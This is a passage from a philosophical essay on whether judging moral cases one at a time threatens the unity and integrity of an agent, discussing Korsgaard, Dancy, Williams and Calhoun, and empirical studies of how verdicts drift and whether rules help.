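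## Whether deciding one case at a time leaves a unified agent

Someone may learn from earlier cases to judge new ones well. But the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that if a person took each case entirely on its own, there would be no agent to judge it, only a series of impulses that each produced a movement in turn. If Korsgaard is right, the problem with treating cases this way is more serious than inconsistency, because the person would not be deciding anything.

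### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard (2022), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (first published in 1999), objects that the familiar picture of reason and passion as two forces fighting for control of a person leaves out the person. If a man's movements are only the result of this fight, it is unclear how his actions differ from his blushes. If he stands apart from both forces and chooses between them, it is unclear on what basis he chooses.

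She prefers Plato's comparison between a soul and a city. The people of a city might ask for a road, the rulers decide whether to build it, and others carry out the decision. In a person, appetite proposes an action, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision. The resulting action belongs to the whole person. Garnett (2011) illustrates the idea in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* with a demand that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology. The demand is Canada's if the Canadian foreign minister makes it, but only the pundit's if a Canadian pundit does.

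Smith (2005), in *Willing and Normativity*, explains Korsgaard's view with the example of a student who wants to go to a party but also wants to study for a test. The student decides to study because she thinks that work should come before pleasure. On this view, to see the decision as her own, she must identify with the principle that settled it. Otherwise, the principle would be a third force that happened to favor studying, and she would only be watching her desires conflict.

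The second step concerns a principle that covers only the present case. Korsgaard calls acting on such a principle "particularistic willing." The student's reason for studying would apply only this once, and she would not need a reason to decide differently next time. She could not say that she studied because she felt like it, since "I'll do whatever I feel like doing" covers many other occasions. She could only give in to this urge, without classifying it as any kind of urge. But then nothing would distinguish her from the urge or connect it to the one that replaces it, and she would be what Korsgaard calls "a mere heap" of impulses.

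Korsgaard concludes that anyone who wills at all must will universally, as Kant's supreme principle requires. As Garnett explains, this means only that the student regards studying as worth doing for the sake of her degree in all relevantly similar circumstances. A burglar could regard picking locks in the same way. In a later article, *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Korsgaard says that acting on a principle we have chosen makes our actions our own, but that Kant still needed to prove that this is connected to morality.

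### How universal a principle has to be

Korsgaard allows much of what particularists want. She accepts that an agent may need a new principle for every occasion, because each occasion may differ in a relevant way from the last. The principle can be very specific, as long as the agent thinks it would apply again if the same circumstances came up. Korsgaard distinguishes three ways of treating a principle:

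- General: it applies to a wide range of similar cases, and we expect exceptions.
- Absolutely universal: it applies to every case of exactly a certain kind.
- Provisionally universal: it applies to every case of a certain kind, unless there is a good reason why it should not.

Her model for provisional universality is the everyday belief that striking a match produces a flame. Wind or water can prevent this, and we may not know everything else that could. But when a match fails to light, we assume something was different and look for it. Her practical example is someone who becomes a doctor because she wants to. If everyone wanted to be a doctor and became one, the economy would collapse, so wanting to be a doctor is a good enough reason only if society needs doctors. Someone who had not thought of this could add this condition to her reason.

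Provisional universality is enough for Korsgaard's argument. Suppose a woman misses lunch with a friend to help an injured cyclist, because she thinks an injury justifies breaking a trivial promise. A month later, she passes another injured cyclist on her way to lunch, but paramedics are already treating him, so she does not stop. A rule of thumb allows unexplained exceptions, but if she treats her principle as provisionally universal, she has to explain this one, which she can easily do by pointing to the paramedics. She would be willing particularistically only if she thought her first decision had no bearing on the second.

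*Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests* disputes this as an interpretation of Kant. It says that Kant treated duties such as the duty not to lie as conclusions of arguments. If one of them is wrong, we should correct the premises and draw a new conclusion rather than patch the old one. In the meantime, Kant expected exceptions but did not revise the duties to include them, much as we might use a calculation we know is rough.

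Particularists may also ask why anyone should keep revising a principle if its exceptions never run out. Korsgaard says that the aim is to make a provisionally universal principle absolutely universal. But her argument about agency requires only that the woman see an unexplained exception as a problem, not that the revisions ever end.

### Garnett's objections

Garnett doubts that an agent has to identify with a principle. The student might instead identify with a higher-order desire, which is a desire about her other desires, such as wanting her ambition to win whenever it conflicts with her wish for fun. She would then see this desire as an expression of who she is, not as a third force alongside her ambition and her wish for fun. She could therefore see herself as the cause of her studying, even though she has consulted only her desires.

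Korsgaard could reply that the student has stopped reflecting too soon. If she stepped back again, she would see that her higher-order desire was just another force inside her, and she would have to ask whether to endorse it. Garnett answers that the student could step back from a principle too. She might wonder whether she really believes that work should come before pleasure, or whether her parents drummed it into her. She would then need a higher principle to decide, and she could step back from that one as well.

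Korsgaard has said elsewhere that this regress stops at principles that are part of reasoning itself, because nobody needs a further reason to follow them. Garnett objects that she cannot assume this here, since her argument against particularistic willing is supposed to prove that acting requires such principles. He says most people avoid Hamlet's fate by breaking off their reflections when they have to act, and then acting on whatever desire or principle they identify with at that point.

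Even if an agent must identify with something, what she identifies with may not have to be general. Garnett borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot bring herself to sign the papers. She has not changed her mind about the reasons, but she wants to keep her child and wants to act on that desire. Garnett sees no reason to deny that she is an agent.

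Korsgaard discusses a similar challenge in a footnote. Someone who willed particularistically might try to distinguish herself from her desire by thinking, "I am the one who acts on that". But if she cannot describe the desire as belonging to any type, "that" can only mean the desire she is acting on now, and her thought is the empty one that she is acting on the desire she is acting on.

Garnett replies that the mother can describe her desire as a desire to keep her child, but she has no wish for other mothers to act on desires of that type, or to act on one herself if she has another child. Her child may know that his blanket is a blanket, yet want only that one and not another exactly like it. So a person can think in general terms while willing only a particular thing.

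The mother's desire is less particular than it looks, so her case may not show that people can act without willing anything universal. Her desire concerns only one child, but she will presumably still want to keep that child next week and next year. If she cheerfully signed the papers the next morning and could not say what had changed, it would be much harder to see her refusal as an expression of who she is. Her attachment connects her decisions over time, even though it does not extend to other children.

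By contrast, *The Politics of the Self* describes hypothetical creatures whose concerns at one moment have no connection with their concerns at any other. Korsgaard's description of a heap fits them well, but it does not fit everyone who acts without thinking about other cases. In the comments on Smith's post, a reader describes correcting a misspelling with no thought of future ones. But the reader also admits to a general aversion to misspellings, which would explain correcting the next one too.

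Garnett further objects that the argument against particularistic willing seems to imply that a person either wills universally or is not an agent at all. But Korsgaard also holds that people who act badly are still agents, though defective ones, just as a badly built house is still a house. She therefore holds that some principles unify a person better than others. One of her examples is Jeremy, an aimless student who is always halfway through one thing when something else distracts him.

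It is more plausible that unity comes in degrees than that Jeremy is not an agent. If so, someone who judges case by case need not lose her unity as an agent. She may be a little less unified than someone with firm principles, or her attachments and plans may make her just as unified.

### Later attempts to save the argument

Korsgaard describes a reflective person as "backing up" from a desire and asking whether to act on it. Critics object that this treats desires as alien forces and leaves it mysterious how they could give anyone a reason to act. Pendlebury (2025), in *The Kantian's Desire*, replies that even if desires do not come from reason, reason can make them matter. On Pendlebury's reading of Kant, all human beings have their own happiness as an end, and it consists in satisfying their desires in a way that fits together over their whole lives. A student's desire to go to a party,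 for example, matters because satisfying it could be part of the student's happiness. Pendlebury is not sure that Korsgaard could adopt this account, and suspects that if she could not, the problem lies in her view of practical reason.

This helps to explain how someone could step back from a desire and still take it seriously, but not why she must then decide by a universal principle. In *Universality and the Reflective Self* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Nagel had already asked Korsgaard why a reflective self has to decide on the basis of reasons, which imply generality. If an idea of her life as a whole is enough to organise a person's desires, someone who judges case by case can have such an idea too.

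In *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, Pauer-Studer (2017) defends the more modest claim that Kant's principle is part of morality but not of agency in general. A chess player who keeps moving her pawns sideways is still acting, though she has stopped playing chess. Similarly, someone who rejected the basic requirements of morality could still be an agent, though not a moral one. For Pauer-Studer, these requirements include asking whether other people could accept the principles behind our actions. A case-by-case judge could at least ask whether others could accept her reasons.

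### Is Dancy's particularist a heap?

Dancy's particularist does not will particularistically in Korsgaard's sense, which would mean using a reason once and then discarding it. She stops for an injured cyclist because he is hurt, and other people can be hurt too. Dancy agrees that if she later meets someone whose injury gives her no reason to stop, some difference between the cases must explain why. Someone who had discarded her reason after the first case would see nothing to explain.

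Korsgaard thinks that once the woman has found the explanation, she should revise her principle to mention paramedics, whereas Dancy thinks she never needed a principle. This disagreement does not seem to affect whether she is a unified agent. She has connected her two decisions by explaining why the paramedics made a difference, whether or not she revises her principle.

Another of Korsgaard's arguments, in *The Activity of Reason* (2009), is a greater threat to Dancy. She criticises philosophers such as Derek Parfit and Joseph Raz for thinking that reasons exist independently of us and that our task is to recognise them, a view similar to Dancy's. She asks why such reasons should ever add up to a decision, since there might just be some considerations for an act and others against it. She also thinks it would be a happy accident if the world contained reasons just when we needed them. In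 her view, we make reasons ourselves by using rational principles to decide which of our impulses to endorse.

These are good questions, but they aren't specific to case-by-case judgment. Someone who believes that reasons exist independently of us and that general principles describe them would face the same questions. Perhaps reasons sometimes fail to settle what to do, as they did for the woman who could not rank medicine and furniture making. Korsgaard admits that every theory has trouble giving decisive answers in all cases.

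Korsgaard has a different complaint about people like McDowell's kind person. She grants that there is reason to think Aristotle's virtues help make someone an agent. But she argues that they do not explain how a person makes herself one, and that Aristotle therefore cannot explain moral responsibility. A woman whose upbringing made her kind, and who never questioned it, would be partly just lucky. But she could question her responses one at a time, for instance by asking whether she had spared a friend's feelings at a stranger's expense.

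### Fidelity to principles

Korsgaard describes integrity as the metaphysical essence of morality for both Plato and Kant. She means the unity that makes someone the author of her actions. But integrity also involves standing by one's commitments even when it means sacrifice. Many people think this requires fidelity to principles, which a case-by-case judge does not have.

In the *Republic*, Plato's characters ask whether it is better to be just even if one ends up on the rack. Korsgaard argues that a commitment to be just unless things get too difficult is not a commitment to justice. Suppose a woman is hiding a fugitive from unjust persecution and is tortured into revealing where he is. She was committed to keeping the secret and, understandably, failed. Her failure does not show that her commitment had an exception for torture, because if she had held out, nobody would say that she had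 broken a commitment to give in.

This looks awkward for someone who weighs every case afresh, since the pain is a feature of the case once the torture begins. But the woman can decide beforehand that no pain would justify betraying the fugitive. Dancy maintains that firm conviction need not rest on principle, and her case seems to support him, since she may be more certain that she must not betray the fugitive than she is of any principle about secrets. A conviction is firm if threats and bribes do not change it, and people can hold a verdict on a single case more firmly than a principle. New evidence should still be able to change a firm conviction, for example if she learns that the fugitive is a murderer.

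Sticking to a principle is also not enough for integrity. The employee who adopts each new firm's moral opinions would not gain integrity by following the principle that one should always agree with one's employer.

Unity is not enough for moral integrity either. Pauer-Studer points out that evil people often plan carefully and may be unified. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, partly defends Korsgaard by arguing that highly effective villains are mostly fictional. Hitler, for instance, did not get up until ten, spent his mornings ranting at his generals and slept in the afternoons. This defence is weak because a person can be lazy without being divided about what he wants.

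### Commitments that make up a life

Bernard Williams connected integrity with the commitments that make up a person's life. His best-known discussion is in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), where he imagines George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get George a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George refuses, someone else will take the job and do the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian would probably tell George to accept.

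Williams objects that George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, not just one preference to add to everyone else's. If he had to give it up whenever other people's plans changed the calculation, his actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

Commitments of this kind need not be principles. Frankfurt's mother is committed to one child, and someone else might be committed to a village or to finishing a novel, without thinking that other people should do the same. A case-by-case judge can therefore have them, but she cannot reconsider them every time they matter. If George asked himself every Monday whether his opposition to weapons still outweighed the salary, that opposition would hardly be a commitment, even if he always answered yes. Like a plan, a commitment has to settle some questions in advance, but a person who gives up a commitment may also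 lose part of what she lives for.

A commitment can also conflict with morality. In a case Williams made famous, the painter Gauguin leaves his family to paint in Tahiti. Chappell observes that leaving seems to make Gauguin more unified but less moral, so unity and morality appear to be different kinds of integrity. Chappell suggests that for Korsgaard, the verdict on Gauguin might depend on whether he correctly decides that his marriage promise expresses his true self or that it rests on a misunderstanding of what he is trying to become. Chappell says this sounds at least as existentialist as Kantian.

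Korsgaard may also emphasize unity too much. Chappell notes that on a view associated with Williams and Martha Nussbaum, it can be rational to remain conflicted, because a person's values may really conflict. If so, someone who feels torn between a sick parent and her work does not lack integrity just because no principle unites the two.

### Standing for a judgment before others

Cheshire Calhoun, in *Standing for Something* (1995), argues that integrity is also a social virtue. People can lack it even in matters that have little to do with their deepest commitments, as when a critic praises a dull book to please its publisher. Calhoun thinks a person with integrity stands for her own best judgment before other people, who are also trying to work out what is worth doing. People who lie about their views or abandon them for a reward fail to do this.

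Of these accounts, Calhoun's may suit a case-by-case judge best, because a person's best judgment can be about a single case. Suppose a nurse says in a meeting that the hospital should not have sent a certain patient home, although she knows the senior doctor will be angry. She is standing for something even if she has no general view about when patients should go home.

But if she sends a similar patient home the next day and defends that decision, she owes it to her colleagues to name a relevant difference between the cases. They can learn little from her judgment if she says only that the cases felt different. She should also listen to their objections, since they are trying to find the right answer too.

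The nurse may turn out to be wrong. Korsgaard thinks that if someone believes she ought to do something, then in a sense she really ought to do it, even if she should have reached a different conclusion. This helps explain why the nurse's colleagues could respect her for speaking up while believing that she was mistaken, though her mistake could still harm the patient.

### Intellectual integrity

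Someone can stand bravely by her judgments and still be dishonest with herself in forming them. Intellectual integrity requires her to follow the evidence when it goes against her interests, and to take responsibility for her past judgments.

As Chappell explains, Korsgaard argues that it is incoherent to decide what to believe by asking only what would be most useful to believe. Suppose a manager wants to believe that a complaint against him is false, because that belief would be useful to him. To know that the belief would be useful, he must already have tried to work out whether it really would be. He therefore cannot replace truth with usefulness altogether.

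That seems right, but he can still leave the complaint unread. Most failures of intellectual integrity are ordinary ones like this. To avoid them, a case-by-case judge has to look for facts she would rather not find, such as evidence that someone she has publicly condemned is innocent. This requirement concerns how she inquires and does not depend on a moral principle.

Particularists often compare good judgment to perception, and Korsgaard's account of perception implies a further requirement. She argues that someone who takes herself to be seeing an object must think she would have the same experience if she came back tomorrow and nothing had changed. Otherwise, she could not regard the experience as a way of knowing about the object, and her mind would be a heap of unrelated experiences.

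Something similar should be true of a judge who says she can see that a remark was cruel. If the same remark does not seem cruel to her the next day, she has to conclude that one impression was mistaken or find something she overlooked. A particularist can hardly object, because this follows from treating judgment as a way of finding out what is right.

Owning one's judgments over time is harder when one's values change. In a story by Parfit that Chappell retells, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals plans to give away his estates. He expects to become more conservative as he grows older and richer, so he arranges that the plan can be cancelled only with his wife's permission, and makes her promise never to give it. He tells her that his younger self is his real self, and that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as dead.

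Korsgaard asks why he cannot hold himself to the plan if his wife can. In her view, he should treat his later opinions as his own and ask now whether the reasons he expects to find convincing when he is older are good ones. If they are, he should reconsider his plan, and if not, he should commit himself to resisting them.

The same applies to judgments a person made in the past. Suppose a magistrate finds that last spring she excused a theft that she would punish today. She can stand by her earlier verdict, or admit that it was wrong and explain what she has learned since. Saying only that she used to see things differently would be evasive. But she can defend or correct the earlier verdict in this way only if she notices that her judgment has changed, and she may miss a slow enough change.

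## How case-by-case judgment drifts, and whether rules do better

A teacher accepts an essay one day late without taking off marks, because the student had a cold. The next student also had a cold, and his essay is two days late. One more day hardly matters, so she excuses him too. Each student after that is a day later than the one before, and she compares each essay with the last one she excused. Twenty essays after the first, she excuses one that is 21 days late. She would have refused it at the start, and nothing she has learned since explains the change.

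Her standard has drifted, and generalists can argue that a rule would have prevented the drift. Whether they are right depends on what causes drift and what kind of rule they have in mind.

### How small steps add up

The teacher treats a new essay like the last one if they differ by no more than one day. Each step looks reasonable. But two essays that are each close to a third may not be close to each other, so her limit can move by n days after n essays. The man with the electric device in Quinn's story has the same problem with his pain.

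Her limit moves by the full twenty days only if every step goes the same way. If each step were as likely to make her stricter as more lenient, she would typically end up about √20 days (between four and five) from where she began. Serious drift therefore usually requires steady pressure in one direction. Students may hear what she allowed last time and ask for a little more, or she may dislike arguments.

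She could compare every new essay with the first one instead. She would then excuse essays up to two days late, no matter how many she marked. She needs no principle for this, only an accurate memory of one case. But the first essay doesn't help much with one that is six days late, which is neither very similar to it nor obviously too late to excuse.

It helps to have settled cases on both sides of the line. Suppose the teacher also remembers refusing an essay that was 11 days late, from another student with a cold. She can now treat each new essay like the closer settled case, which puts the line at six days. But she must be careful about what she counts as settled. Suppose two more essays arrive, one five days late and one seven.

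| How she compares | Five days late | Seven days late |
|---|---|---|
| Counts new verdicts as settled, judges the five-day essay first | Excused | Excused |
| Counts new verdicts as settled, judges the seven-day essay first | Refused | Refused |
| Uses only the two original cases, in either order | Excused | Refused |

In the first row, the five-day essay is closer to the one she excused, so she excuses it. The seven-day essay is then two days from an excused essay and four from a refused one, so she excuses that too. In the second row, she starts with the seven-day essay, and the same reasoning leads her to refuse both. She has treated like cases alike throughout, yet both students' marks depend on which essay she picked up first.

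Real cases differ in more than one respect, and a particularist would add that lateness need not count the same way in every case. But drift can occur wherever cases differ in degree, as insults and gifts to officials do.

A principle does not necessarily prevent drift. If a teacher's principle is to excuse lateness when the student has a good reason, she may accept flu at first, then a cold, then a bad night's sleep. A limit of six days is much harder to stretch because it is precise, but many moral principles lack that precision.

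### How much verdicts change in a week

Drift is hard to measure if people's verdicts are unstable anyway. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. About a week later they rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

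The second time, 49 per cent of the ratings were different, and 14 per cent had crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. More than half the participants crossed it on at least one dilemma. Few of them seem to have changed their minds for a reason. When 241 of them came back for a third week, those who had changed a rating before were more likely to change it again. Only 16 per cent of them reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

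Some of this may be careless clicking, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge. People also moved in both directions, so it isn't drift. But it could contribute to drift in someone who used last week's verdict as the standard for this week's, because each accidental shift would become the new starting point.

These results do not clearly favour principles. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared them with earlier studies in which people rated general moral statements twice, and those ratings were about as stable as the verdicts on dilemmas. Someone who consults her principles each week may therefore find that they have changed too.

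### When clear cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that standards can shift in one direction. In the first study, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For some students, blue dots became rare after the first 200. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the other students' standards stayed the same.

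The effect still occurred when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when they told students to be consistent, and when they also paid them for consistency. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

In the last of the seven studies, 84 students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them that it cures itching. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half the students, that share later fell to about 4 per cent, and these students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the other students did not.

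A particularist might say that context had changed the cases. Levari and colleagues agree that some standards should move with context. A shopper who can find no yellow bananas is right to count speckled ones as ripe. But whether it is wrong to trick someone into itching does not depend on how many worse proposals the reviewer has read that afternoon. A student who noticed this influence on her judgment would hardly have offered it as a reason. The researchers tried warnings and payment only with dots, so we don't know whether either would have helped with the proposals.

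Later experiments have repeated the result with colours and found some of its limits. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, analysed how 51 people judged dots with and without feedback. Without feedback, people again called more borderline dots blue as blue dots became rare. When the researchers told them after every dot whether they were right, the shift reversed, and they called fewer dots blue. One explanation is that people without feedback notice that they seldom answer "blue" and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice how often their "blue" answers are wrong.

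So people's standards shifted even when they got feedback. An ethics board gets no such feedback, because nobody can tell it after each verdict whether the proposal really was unethical.

A 2022 paper by Levari offers a more promising result. It found that the shift shrank or disappeared if the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. This fits the theory that people judge a thing partly by where it falls between the most extreme things they have seen. If the same is true of ethical judgments, a board could keep its judgments steadier by occasionally rereading a few outrageous proposals from its files. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025), which discusses Levari's result, also describes studies in which judgments of women's body size shifted but judgments of men's did not, so the effect may depend on what is being judged.

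Drift could also affect how a judge compares cases. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, people judged only how similar colours looked, without naming them, and their answers still depended on which colours were common. If moral similarity behaves this way, a judge's sense of which cases are close would change, and she could drift even if she compared each new case carefully with her settled ones.

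### Does gradual misconduct go unnoticed?

In an experiment reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people approved or rejected estimates of how much money was in a jar. The jar always held about $10. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned 4 per cent of every estimate they approved, but there was a one in ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was too far out.

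For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then saw the same six inflated estimates. The paper reports that participants approved 52 per cent of these after the gradual rise and 24 per cent after the jump.

This is almost exactly the teacher's situation, but the result is no longer good evidence. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report how they obtained the data for their joint papers, that a direct replication of one of the paper's studies had not confirmed the original results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He adds that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data.

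Research is divided on whether people slide gradually into misconduct themselves. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First* describes four experiments that found the opposite pattern for corruption. Drift by small steps is possible, but these studies do not establish how much wrongdoing it explains.

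### Philosophers and the order of cases

Training may protect people from this drift. Some philosophers who rely on their intuitions about cases have said it does, a claim that Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same pairs of cases in different orders.

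In one case, someone saves five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In another, someone saves the five by pushing a person into its path. People tend to judge switching more harshly if they have just read about pushing. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and those with doctorates who specialised in ethics were no less affected.

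Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about principles, including the doctrine of double effect, on which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Someone who thinks that switching is permissible and pushing is not can appeal to this doctrine. Of the ethicists, 62 per cent endorsed it when the order of the cases had encouraged them to judge the cases differently, compared with 29 per cent when the order had encouraged them to judge the cases alike. Order affected principles less regularly than verdicts, and the effect varied with the kind of case, but it suggests that some philosophers were choosing principles to fit verdicts they had already reached.

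In a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among people who said they knew the trolley problem or had already had a stable opinion about it.

These results are awkward for both sides. A case-by-case judge should not reach different verdicts because of the order in which she met the cases. The order may have mattered because people were trying to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing may notice how similar switching is and condemn that too, much as the teacher refused the five-day essay because she had just refused the seven-day one. But a generalist can use a principle to correct a verdict only if she held the principle first, rather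 than choosing it because it fit the verdict.

### Special pleading

The teacher has now refused an essay because it was a week late. She is also a week late in returning her marks, but she thinks this is excusable because she has had relatives to stay. Dancy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this special pleading, which means believing that an act would be wrong for most people but making an exception for oneself.

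Dancy distinguishes special pleading from backsliding, in which someone admits that an act is wrong and does it anyway. People sometimes recommend principles as a cure for backsliding, on the grounds that principles strengthen a weak will. Dancy doubts that there is much evidence for this. He also points out that a person can backslide only after deciding what is right, so backsliding does not show that she needed a principle to decide.

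He takes special pleading more seriously, because it distorts the decision itself. One's own case always differs in some way from other people's, and a dishonest judge can use that difference. The teacher can point out that she has ninety essays to mark, while no student had to write ninety. Goldman's test would require her to show that this difference matters in other cases too, but she can easily pass if she chooses those cases herself.

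Special pleading can cause drift. If the teacher excuses herself for being a week late, ten days may not seem much worse next time. Her interests always favour leniency towards herself, so these small shifts will not cancel out.

### Deciding before it matters

McKeever and Ridge recommend principles as a protection against special pleading. A person can adopt a principle when she has nothing to gain either way, and then hold herself to it when she does. In September, before she has any marking, the teacher might decide that two weeks is long enough for anyone to return marks unless they are ill. In December she can still think of differences between herself and other people, but she will have to explain why having relatives to stay excuses her when she did not think of it as an excuse in September.

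In *The Nature of Rationality*, Robert Nozick (1993) describes what principles do for a person besides making her predictable to others. A principle can let her decide in advance which considerations count and ignore the rest, including those that come to mind only because she wants a certain answer. Looking for a principle can also test a verdict. If she can find no acceptable general principle that supports it, she has reason to suspect that she reached it because she wanted to. A particularist would object that a sound verdict may have no such principle behind it, so the test will sometimes reject good verdicts.

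Nozick also thinks that principles help with temptation, because they make one act stand for many. Here he draws on the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who argues that people discount future rewards in a way that makes their preferences reverse. A simple version of Ainslie's formula is:

- value now = size of the reward ÷ (1 + delay in days)

Suppose that at four o'clock the teacher can skim the remaining essays and go home early. Going home early is worth 60 to her, and she gets the benefit at once. Marking the essays carefully is worth 100, but she will not feel the benefit until tomorrow. Five days before, going home early was worth 60 ÷ 6 = 10 and careful marking 100 ÷ 7, or about 14, so she planned to mark carefully. Now going home early is worth 60 and careful marking only 100 ÷ 2 = 50, so she is tempted to skim.

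But suppose she will face the same choice every day for ten days, and she believes she will choose the same way each day as she does today. The ten early evenings are worth about 176 to her now in total, and the careful marking about 202, so she prefers to mark carefully, starting today. Ainslie calls this way of tying choices together a personal rule.

The rule works only while she believes that today's choice is a sign of what she will do later. If she can persuade herself that today is different, she can finish early and still expect to mark carefully tomorrow. Ainslie therefore thinks that people with strong temptations need bright lines. A former alcoholic may find it easier to drink nothing than to drink moderately, because moderate drinking has no obvious limit.

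A particularist can have personal rules, just as she can have Bratman's policies, but she gives up case-by-case judgment in the matters they cover.

### Dancy's reply

Dancy thinks the remedy for poor moral judgment is better judgment of the same kind. In his view, someone who has twisted the reasons in her own favour should look at them again, as hard as she can, and ask whether she is really so different from other people. He admits that this can fail, but says that appealing to a principle can fail too.

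People can also reinterpret or change their principles to fit a conclusion they already favor. A dishonest teacher who has promised to return marks within two weeks "unless ill" can decide that a headache counts as illness, or excuse the delay by adopting a new principle about the importance of family. The ethicists in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study seem to have let their verdicts influence their principles even without a selfish motive.

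But the experiments give some reason to doubt that looking again is enough. The order of the cases still affected philosophers' judgments when they had time to reflect, and students' standards for what counted as a blue dot shifted even when they were instructed and offered money to keep them constant. None of these people was deciding about her own interests, and someone making a real decision might try harder than a volunteer judging hypothetical trolley cases. Still, if looking again cannot correct a bias that people have no wish to keep, it seems unlikely to reliably correct one that benefits them.

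Someone rechecking a judgment needs to consider more than the present case. The teacher could reread the essay she excused in September, or ask a colleague who has no stake in the answer. She could also imagine that a colleague she dislikes had returned marks a week late because of visitors. None of this requires a principle, so Dancy could accept it all as advice on how to look at a case.

### Experts and formulas

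Psychologists have directly compared judgment with rules in fields where predictions can be checked. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies comparing experts, who combined the available facts in their heads, with formulas that combined them the same way every time. Both made predictions such as a patient's diagnosis, a student's grades or whether a prisoner would reoffend.

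On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. They did clearly better in nearly half the studies, roughly as well in about as many, and clearly worse in only eight. More experienced experts did not close the gap, and experts did relatively worse when they could also use interviews with the people concerned.

Jennifer Zamzow's *Rules and Principles in Moral Decision Making* (2015) uses this kind of evidence against particularism. Particularists often say that people who rely on principles become rigid and overlook details. Zamzow replies that in other fields, people can learn when to apply a rule and when not to, and rules tend to outperform even experts, so moral principles probably help people make better moral decisions.

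The argument is a good reply to the assumption that attending to every detail must produce better judgments. The experts in Grove's studies could consider any details they liked, and this seldom helped. But applying the argument to ethics raises several difficulties.

The main difference is that Grove and colleagues could score the answers. A prisoner reoffends or does not, so designers can choose a formula's weights by checking it against what happened to earlier prisoners. Nobody can check in this way whether it was right to break a lunch promise. Without agreed outcomes, we cannot say that a moral formula is 10 per cent more accurate than a wise person, or use outcomes to decide how much weight the formula should give to a promise.

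The principles moral philosophers defend also differ from these formulas. Ross's list of duties identifies what counts for or against an act but leaves the weighing to judgment. The psychologist Robyn Dawes concluded that experts are much better at choosing which facts matter than at combining them. If that is true in ethics, Ross's principles help with choosing the relevant facts, which people already do well.

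A formula can also miss something decisive. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, imagined a formula that correctly predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Particularists could say that morality is full of such exceptions, since a promise made under threat can fail to bind and a lie told in a game of Diplomacy can be harmless. Generalists could answer that people are too quick to think they have found an exception, as special pleaders are. How well formulas would do in ethics depends largely on how common real exceptions are, which neither side has measured.

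Part of the evidence does carry over, because it concerns consistency more than accuracy. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinical psychologists judge from test scores whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula to imitate each psychologist. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, apparently because they weighed the scores in the same way but more consistently.

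Moral judges have lapses too, and we can detect them without knowing the right answers. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14 per cent of the pairs of ratings contradicted each other. If moral judgments can be mistaken at all, at least one rating in each of these pairs was mistaken, so at least 7 per cent of all the ratings were wrong, whichever moral theory is true. A formula modelled on each person's judgments would have avoided the contradictions, but it might still have given wrong answers, and it would have repeated any bias that the person showed both times.

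### Rules that preserve mistakes

A rule that prevents drift also prevents improvement. Suppose the teacher's limit of six days is too strict and students with a bad cold deserve ten. If she follows the rule, her verdicts will be consistent, but year after year she will wrongly refuse every essay that these students hand in seven to ten days late. If she decided case by case, she might waver and excuse some of them.

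Dancy thinks this is the greater danger. Generalists sometimes praise the person of principle because nobody can move her, but Dancy points out that this is a virtue only if she is right, and he calls "incorrigible error" the worst of all worlds. Ainslie thinks people need personal rules, but he also warns that these rules can become compulsive. A person may keep following a rule long after it has stopped helping her, because she fears that one exception would destroy it.

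In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned that helping a slave escape is stealing. He decides he ought to turn in his friend Jim, but when the moment comes, he cannot do it. He blames himself for weakness, but his feelings about Jim are a better guide than his principle. If he had bound himself to the principle in advance, so that his feelings could not influence him, he would have done something terrible.

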